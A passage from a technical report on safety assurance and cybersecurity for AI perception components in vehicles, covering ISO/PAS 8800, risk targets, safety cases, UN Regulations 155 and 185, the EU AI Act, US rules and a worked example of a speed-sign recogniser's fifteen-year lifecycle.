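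This requirement implies that the training set should cover charging and discharging, hot and cold weather, and cells of different ages. Skoglund and colleagues used an existing model that performs well at 25 °C and was trained only on six discharge cycles. They argue that the results are still illustrative for charging. In a product, the lack of charging data would disqualify the model, because overcharging happens while the battery charges.

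The design step added a simple monitor without AI alongside the model. The monitor reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the model's estimate. A typical lithium-ion cell is full at 4.2 volts, so the monitor can act at that voltage regardless of the model's estimate. But if the monitor can't catch every dangerous failure of the model, the model itself has to meet some of the safety requirements.

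Verification tests the AI system against its own requirements, and validation then checks that it works safely in the complete vehicle. Skoglund and colleagues tested robustness by forcing single bits of the inputs to 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle. The inputs were voltage, current and temperature, scaled to between 0 and 1 and stored as 64-bit floating-point numbers. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors. Forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other two inputs, but the temperature faults affected the estimate least. Engineers therefore cannot predict the effect on the estimate from the size of the input error alone.

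The number format explains much of the pattern. If the last exponent bit of an input of 0.8 sticks at 1, the value doubles to 1.6. If the bit before it sticks at 1 when the input is 0.4, the value quadruples, also to 1.6. Both results are outside the permitted range, so a monitor with a range check would catch them. But if one of the leading exponent bits sticks at 0, 0.8 becomes practically zero, which is a permitted value, so the monitor has to compare the input with another sensor to detect the fault.

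These pieces are part of the assurance argument, the reasoning for why the evidence is sufficient. For the battery, the argument is that either the estimate is accurate enough or the monitor blocks it before the battery overheats. The experiments support only part of this argument, because Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor to future work.

The last step is monitoring the model in operation. As battery cells age, the relation the model learned between voltage and charge becomes less accurate. After the car has been parked for several hours, it can compare the model's estimate of the charge with a separate estimate based on the resting battery's voltage. If the two estimates increasingly differ across the fleet, the carmaker has to retrain the model and approve it again before release. A pedestrian detector has no equivalent check, and its maker may learn of a missed pedestrian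 only from a crash or a driver's intervention.

### From a risk target to a detector's error rate

Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 starts too late, because it assumes that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each AI component. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 supposedly describe how to do this. But ISO 26262 calls for developers to fix every known error, which is impossible for perception, and ISO 21448 is vague about how to divide up the risk. A developer of an automated car therefore starts the lifecycle without the error rates needed for its first step.

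A simple calculation shows what is missing. Let e be the number of times per hour that the car must brake for a pedestrian, m the probability that the detector misses the pedestrian, and b the probability that the backup also fails when the detector has missed. The rate of collisions from missed pedestrians is then roughly

e × m × b.

Suppose the target is at most one failure in 100 million hours, the relevant kind of pedestrian encounter happens once in 1,000 hours, and the backup fails in one of every 100 cases in which it is needed. The detector can then miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000 if the system is to meet the target. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent encounters without a miss would show that it does, and testers can stage many of them on a track.

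The value of b is much harder to demonstrate. It requires 300 cases in which the detector missed a pedestrian, and the backup must have worked in all of them. At one miss per 1,000 encounters and one encounter per 1,000 hours, collecting these cases in ordinary driving would take 300 million hours, as long as testing the whole car. The calculation reduces testing only if engineers can provoke realistic misses or justify treating the two channels as independent.

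Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) offer one possible reply to the objection in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. They examined a module that decides whether a car is on a motorway where the driver may take their hands off the wheel. The HARA rated wrong activation as QM (2 + 2 + 2 = 6), but ISO 21448 still required them to assess the remaining risk because severity and controllability were both above zero. They gave the module measurable requirements and proposed that engineers estimate the risk from test results, compare it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tighten the requirements until the risk is low enough.

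The loop is sensible, but the example also supports the objection. One requirement allows a single wrong classification in ten hours. At 100 km/h, that is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the target is met only if 999 of 1,000 wrong classifications have no serious consequence. Abbaspour and colleagues do not say how to show this. The same requirement sets a minimum of 99% correct classifications. At five results a second, this would permit 1,800 errors in ten hours, so it adds nothing to the stricter limit. None of their nine consolidated requirements covers an attacker who sends false satellite-positioning signals.

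The objection is therefore valid, but a project can fill the gap in the standards. Werling and colleagues filled it for BMW's traffic-jam system by modelling each hazardous scenario and simulating how sensor uncertainties affect the risk. They also limit their objection to automated driving. If a driver can handle most failures, the target may be as modest as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, which 3,000 failure-free hours can demonstrate.

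### A short safety case with an attack claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) builds its safety case with Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. The method breaks a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. It also requires developers to list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, and either refute them or openly accept them as remaining risk. This counteracts the temptation to collect only favourable evidence. Chen and colleagues note that developers sometimes write safety cases to document decisions they have already made.

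The following example concerns a pedestrian detector for emergency braking. Its main claim is that the detector is acceptably safe at up to 60 km/h on lit streets, when it uses one named combination of hardware and software and the driver remains responsible. The figures are illustrative.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 keeps the vehicle within its risk target | Risk calculation for each scenario | Rain weakens the detector and the backup together |
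| The data represent the streets where the car will drive | Counts by road user, weather and lighting | New vehicle types and clothing |
| The compressed model achieves the miss rate | 3,000 independent encounters without a miss | Most encounters come from a few test tracks |
| The car detects corrupted weights and late results in time | Fault injection on the final computer | The monitor shares a processor with the detector |
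| **Weakest link:** no printed pattern hides a pedestrian in more than 5% of approaches, if skilled attackers have three months and full access to the model | 60 approaches without success for each of the best patterns | Somebody finds a better pattern after the tests |
| The carmaker can restrict the function within days of a new attack | Rehearsal with a test fleet | Some cars have no data connection |

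The attack claim is the weakest because its evidence is a list of failed attempts. Testers can sample encounters from the conditions they expect and calculate how far the true miss rate might differ from the measured one, but they can't draw a representative sample of future attacks. The claim has to name the attackers' time, skill and access to be testable, because nobody could support a general claim that the detector "resists attacks".

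The attack claim might also fail immediately, as it would have for the simulated car that Wang and colleagues tested with T-shirt patterns. A carmaker in that position should add a sensor that the pattern does not affect, or narrow the main claim, instead of deleting the attack claim. Even a successful test result should expire when someone publishes a relevant new attack. The last claim in the table is therefore important despite its position, because it limits how long the car remains exposed if the attack claim is wrong.

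### UN Regulation 155

In the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

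Under the regulation, the manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find and handle risks. The certificate is valid for up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test whether the protection works. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes the requirements as closely matching ISO/SAE 21434.

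Regulation 155 has no separate requirements for learned components. Its threat annex concentrates on servers, communication, updates and stored data or code. Bit-flip attacks and model theft fit this approach fairly well. A sticker on a road sign fits less clearly, because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and the sticker touches none of them. If the manufacturer includes such attacks in its risk assessment, it must deal with them. Whether they are addressed therefore depends largely on whether the approval authority accepts an assessment that leaves them out.

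### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for a new regulation, No. 185, on automated driving systems. It covers systems that perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain, including those that sometimes hand control back to a human. It doesn't cover driver assistance, so it doesn't apply to the emergency-braking detector in the table.

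The regulation is not yet in force. UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force in about a month, but the official notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives the member countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted, and enters into force, only if no more than a fifth of them object. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gives the number of members as 62, so 13 objections would stop it. The members that voted in June were unanimous, so the regulation will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027. Until then, the EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

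Regulation 185 relies more on audits, a safety case and monitoring after sale than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Evidence can come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The draft of a parallel UN text with the same technical requirements obliges manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible and allows authorities to demand further tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

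This approach suits learned components because it does not require a complete specification of a pedestrian, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the authority. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the requirements, but neither it nor the other published summaries mention a required success rate against adversarial examples.

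The comparison with a careful human driver gives some guidance on which deceptive signs a car must resist. If people read a doctored sign as 50 and the car reads it as 80, the car performs worse than a careful driver and the manufacturer must account for the error. A perfect copy of an 80 sign could deceive both, so the comparison alone would not require the car to resist it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* reports a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the comparison, with no single method presumed better.

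### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure, and lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the threats that developers should address where appropriate. But Article 2(2) exempts AI in type-approved vehicles from most of the Act, including Article 15. Instead, Articles 107 and 109 oblige the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules for AI safety components.

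The 2026 Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. This has little direct effect on carmakers, because those duties apply to them only through vehicle law. A carmaker cannot cite compliance with the Act as evidence that its detector resists attacks, and an approval authority cannot refuse a vehicle simply because it fails Article 15. That would change if the Commission added a similar requirement to the type-approval rules.

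### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet the federal safety standards, and do not need government approval before selling them. The road safety agency NHTSA can test cars afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force.

The United States voted for the parallel UN text in June, but under that treaty each country decides whether to turn the text into national law. NHTSA is planning guidance in the meantime. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the agency opened a year-long consultation on 31 July and is considering a chapter on safety cases.

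NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity recommendations are more specific about perception than Regulation 155. They advise manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras, false lidar signals and inputs that provoke false detections in machine learning. But they are voluntary, so a manufacturer may sell a car without testing it against any of these attacks. If an attack later exposes an unreasonable safety risk, NHTSA can treat the weakness as a defect and require a recall. Under the European system, an authority can ask for the evidence before the first sale, though it can judge only the attacks that it or the manufacturer thought to include.

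## Engineering recommendations applied to one component

Vehicle regulations and safety standards leave most design decisions to the carmaker. Several organisations have published more specific advice, but none of it covers attacks, long service life and limited computing power equally well.

### What the published advice covers

The 2024 IEEE tutorial by Yi Wang and colleagues argued that processing data on the vehicle's own chip can help both security and safety.

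Dede and colleagues wrote the broadest advice on dealing with attacks in 2021, for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service. Many of their recommendations concern organisation, such as a security policy that suppliers must follow, or emergency drills that include senior management. Others are technical, such as tamper-resistant sensors and adversarially trained models. Dede and colleagues note elsewhere that some defences need a lot of computation, but none of their five lists of recommendations deals with computing power or energy.

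They also attacked a sign recogniser that they had trained on German road scenes. In one test, faint pixel changes made it detect more than 100 signs in a scene that contained two. In another, a sticker-like patch made it classify a "keep right" sign as "priority road". These were single demonstrations on stored images, so they show what to test for but not how often such attacks succeed. JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) notes that much of the research takes place in the United States and China, and warns that models trained there may have had no examples of Europe's multilingual signs.

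ISO/PAS 8800 covers service life more fully. It has a clause on the period after sale, with sections on field data, retraining, renewed approval and periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument. But ISO's list of related publications includes no cybersecurity standard. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, explicitly names adversarial weaknesses. They conclude that existing standards do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

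Two general guides add advice on ageing systems. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) separately addresses the risk that new threats appear or established safeguards become less effective. In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI and foreign partners published guidance on AI data security. They recommend tracking where training data comes from, signing the data digitally and monitoring it for changes over time.

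| Advice | Attack | Service life | Compute and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Wang and colleagues (2024 tutorial) | Process data on the car's own chip | Raised as a problem | Raised as a problem |
| Dede and colleagues (2021) | Adversarial training, comparison with maps and other sensors | Test every update, keep audit logs, rehearse incidents | No recommendation |
| JRC (2022) | Security tests and audits designed for AI | Secure the update process | No recommendation |
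| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Robustness tests and redundancy | Re-evaluate the safety argument, retrain and re-approve | No clause of its own |
| CISA and partners (2025) | Signed training data of known origin | Watch for changes in the data | No recommendation on the car's computer |
| Abbaspour and colleagues (2026) | Cross-check three kinds of sensor | Check calibration every 10 minutes, update maps daily | Minimum processing rates and reaction times |

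Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm give the most precise figures, but for an example rather than a general standard. They specify how fast the software must react, but not how much spare capacity the computer needs for later defences.

### Processing on the vehicle's own chip

Good reasons support the tutorial's claim about on-board processing. Eight cameras, each delivering 30 images a second with 3 million one-byte values per image, produce 5.8 gigabits a second. A mobile connection could carry this only after heavy compression, which removes detail, and the connection would fail in some tunnels and rural areas. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 33 metres during a one-second interruption. *Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, by Huang, Wang and colleagues, similarly describes lower latency and energy use as advantages of embedded AI over cloud processing.

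On-board processing also improves security and privacy, because an attacker cannot disable perception by jamming the car's connection and most images never leave the vehicle. The time from image to result is easier to predict, provided other software on the same chip cannot delay the perception model.

The disadvantage is that attackers can get hold of the chip. Dede and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone installs a tampered module during maintenance. E-Mobility Engineering reports that in late 2024 thieves reached the internal network of cars through the headlight wiring and bypassed the immobiliser.

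Dede and colleagues suggest running the most critical AI functions on secure embedded components, much as cars use hardware security modules for cryptography. However, such modules are designed for keys and signatures, not for the billions of operations a neural network performs per image. A more realistic design keeps the keys and reference checksums in the secure module and runs the network on the ordinary accelerator.

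The other disadvantage is fixed capacity, since an operator can add servers to a data centre in year eight but cannot easily add computing hardware to a car.

Even with on-board processing, the car still depends on a network. In the example by Abbaspour and colleagues, the system must synchronise its map with a server at least once every 24 hours. Otherwise, it must not drive in full autonomous mode until it gets an update or verifies its position limits with an offline map. This rule is cautious, but it lets anyone disable the function by blocking the connection for a day. A function with a responsible driver can respond less drastically, as in the following example.

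### A sign recogniser from concept to year fifteen

This example is hypothetical, and all its figures are assumptions. A carmaker develops a function that reads speed-limit signs and adapts the car's speed, while the driver remains responsible. The perception software shares a 60-watt computer with other functions. The carmaker gives sign recognition 10% of the processor's time, or 100 milliseconds per second.

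| Stage | Decision | Record to keep | Processor time used per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | A sign may raise the target speed only if the map agrees | HARA and TARA, with the date and the attacks known then | None yet, 100 ms allotted |
| Design | Small network (4 ms), ten images a second, 5 ms for checks | Timing on a hot chip, rules for using the reserve | 45 ms |
| Training and testing | Attack the compressed model on the real car | Data, tools and results for each country | 45 ms |
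| Year 0: sale | Promise 15 years of support, prepare a display-only mode | Safety case, signed model, result of the rehearsal | 45 ms |
| Year 2: routine update | Add new signs, keep suspicious images out | Origin and label of each new image, new errors | 45 ms |
| Year 4: published attack | Restrict the function, then add a second network (2 ms) | Revised TARA, time taken for each step | 65 ms |
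| Year 8: larger model | Install a 6 ms network and a new signature method | Full test results, renewed approval if required | 85 ms |
| Year 12: full computer | Install an 8 ms network, process five images a second | Tests at motorway speed | 55 ms |
| Year 15: end of support | Only display the limit | Final version, notice to owners | 45 ms |

The carmaker makes the most important decision at the concept stage, before anyone has trained a network, when it adopts the map rule and the 1 m/s² limit on deceleration from the earlier speed-limit example. If the map is more than a month old, signs can only lower the speed, so a car without a connection keeps part of the function. Using a simple rule to limit a complex component is an ordinary design pattern. *Toward Safety-Critical Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Based Embedded Automotive Systems* (Blazevic, Veledar and colleagues, 2024) proposes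 combining such patterns with the existing standards.

At the design stage, the engineers leave 55 milliseconds unused, slightly more than the function initially needs. They also document that other functions may borrow this time only for tasks the car can drop without affecting safety. Otherwise, another team would probably use up the reserve before the first attack appears. If the function's demand grew by 10% a year, it would exceed the full allotment after just over eight years.

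One of the checks comes from an example by Abbaspour and colleagues. Every ten minutes, the software measures the reprojection error, which is the distance in the image between where a known point should appear and where it does. If the error exceeds 2 pixels, the car recalibrates the camera. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 2-pixel error corresponds to a rotation of about 0.06 degrees, so the check would easily detect a camera that a workshop had left turned by one degree.

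For testing, the engineers collect signs from every country where they will sell the car. Following another of Abbaspour and colleagues' limits, they allow accuracy to differ by no more than two percentage points between regions. They also print published attack patterns and drive past them at normal speed. They train one version of the network with adversarial examples, but will use it only if it reads genuine signs as well as the ordinary version does.

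From the first day of sale, each car records the signs it reads, the model version, the limit on the map and its own reaction. Dede and colleagues recommend such audit trails so that investigators can reconstruct a decision after an accident. At 100 bytes per sign and 200 signs a day, the log reaches only about 110 megabytes in 15 years. Yang and Wang propose linking each safety goal to the formal rule a monitor checks and to the monitor's log. These links would also help an assessor years later.

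The routine update in year two exposes the training data to attack. Dede and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker puts up a sign that looks like a stop sign but reads "SHOP". Cars stop for it and report an anomaly, and an employee teaches the model not to stop for such signs. After the update, the attacker uses a sticker to change the T on genuine stop signs into an H. The employee was right that "SHOP" is not a traffic sign, but was wrong to teach the model that a near-copy of a safety-critical sign is harmless.

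The same trick could make this car ignore a 30 km/h sign. The carmaker therefore labels such near-copies as "unclear" and excludes them from training until a second person has examined them. The testers also alter single characters on genuine signs and check that the new model doesn't ignore the altered signs.

In year four, someone publishes a sticker pattern that makes the car read 30 as 50. The map rule prevents the error on most streets, because the map shows 30. It fails where the limit recently dropped from 50 to 30 and the map still shows 50, because the false reading then matches the map. Within days, the carmaker switches cars to the display-only mode in areas with recent speed limit changes, while drivers elsewhere keep the function.

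The permanent fix is to retrain the network and add a second, smaller one with a different design that reads the same signs. If the two disagree, the car uses the lower speed limit. An attacker could exploit this rule to slow the car, but only gently. The second network needs 2 milliseconds per image at ten images a second, so it uses 20 of the 55 milliseconds in reserve each second.

By year eight, the countries where the cars are driven have introduced new signs, and some cars have moved to other countries. A larger network handles both changes but reduces the reserve to 15 milliseconds. If the carmaker sold the first cars in 2026, it also has to replace the signature method for updates around then. The start-up code must therefore have supported a second signature method from the beginning.

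In year twelve, the next network, the second network and the checks would together need 105 milliseconds of processing time per second, more than the allotment. The carmaker halves the rate to five images a second, which reduces the total to 55 milliseconds. At 120 km/h, a car then has about nine chances to read a sign that is legible from 60 metres, instead of 18. This is acceptable only if tests show that nine are enough. The carmaker could not halve the rate for an emergency-braking function, which has a tighter time limit.

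When support ends in year fifteen, a final update limits the function to displaying the speed limit. The carmaker will no longer respond to new attacks, so the car should not change its speed because of a sign. The second network is then unnecessary, and its processor time becomes available to functions the carmaker still supports.

### Where the recommendations compete

Larger and more robust models use more energy, but energy hardly matters for this component. Even the full allotment of 10% is only 6 watts. At an hour of driving a day, that is 33 kilowatt-hours over 15 years, enough to drive an electric car about 220 kilometres. The carmaker should base its decisions on processor time, which is the limiting factor. Energy deserves more weight for a complete automated-driving system that draws hundreds of watts.

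Frequent updates leave less time for thorough testing. If a full revalidation takes six weeks, four model updates a year would occupy a test team for 24 weeks. With annual updates, however, a car might not recognise a new sign for up to a year. The carmaker can reduce this conflict by sending map data every day and changing the network's weights only once a year or in an emergency. Map updates need their own checks, but they leave the tested network unchanged.

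Chen and colleagues list continuous learning and adaptation from real-world data among the topics of ISO/PAS 8800, while Dede and colleagues recommend "limited plasticity after deployment". The two are compatible if the carmaker does the training and the car never changes its own weights, so that each approved model stays identical in every car that uses it.

Redundancy costs money and uses processor time. Adding a €30 camera to each of a million cars would cost €30 million. For sign recognition, the map is a cheaper second source because navigation already uses it. The second network requires no new hardware, but it receives images through the same lens as the first, so a scratch or a perfect copy of a sign can cause errors in both. Suppliers may also disagree about who should pay. *Automotive Functional Safety Perspectives* (2024) describes conflicting interests within the supply chain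 as a normal part of safety design.

Dede and colleagues also recommend standardised components and "homogeneous AI solutions". Common components are easier to test and maintain, but if several brands use the same network, one printed pattern may work against all of them. A sensible compromise is to standardise signatures, logs and test procedures but give the two recognisers in a car different designs and training data.

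### An order of priority

*Insides to Trustworthy AI-Based Embedded Systems* (Blazevic, Veledar and Macher, 2024) reports from a workshop of dependability specialists that the assurance of AI-based systems remains unresolved and that no single solution suits every case. The order of the recommendations below is therefore a judgement for this sign recogniser. It gives priority to measures that work even when the attack is not known in advance, and to measures that the carmaker cannot add after sale.

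| Priority | Measure | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limit what a sign can make the car do | Braking calculations. The map rule rests on expert judgement |
| 2 | Secure start-up, error-correcting memory and reserved processor time | Measurements for the memory, on workstation chips. Tesla's experience and judgement for the reserve |
| 3 | Display-only mode and reliable updates | Expert judgement, supported by the many defences that researchers have broken |
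| 4 | Attack tests on the finished car | Measurements on a few commercial cars |
| 5 | Second recogniser with a different design | Mixed, because different networks can make the same errors |
| 6 | Adversarial training or a larger network | Measured benefits and measured losses in accuracy |

The limit on the car's reaction comes first because it needs almost no computation and also helps against accidental misreadings. The hardware measures come second because the carmaker has to choose them years before the first sale. Nobody can calculate in advance how much spare hardware capacity the car will need, but a moderate amount costs little compared with replacing computers in a million cars.

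Attack tests have better measured support than the measures ranked above them, but they rank fourth because they reveal weaknesses without removing them and cover only known attacks. The evidence also covers only a small sample of the cars on sale. Ningfei Wang (2024), in *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements*, notes that earlier studies of commercial sign recognition typically covered only one vehicle model. His group's later tests covered four.

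Adversarial training ranks last because it can make the network worse at recognizing ordinary signs. It would rank higher if tests showed no such loss.

The recommendations would need a different order for a pedestrian detector used in emergency braking. No map shows where pedestrians are, and limiting braking to 1 m/s² would make the function useless. An independent second sensor should therefore come near the top, despite its cost. The OpenPilot simulations by Chen, Xiao and colleagues directly support this measure.
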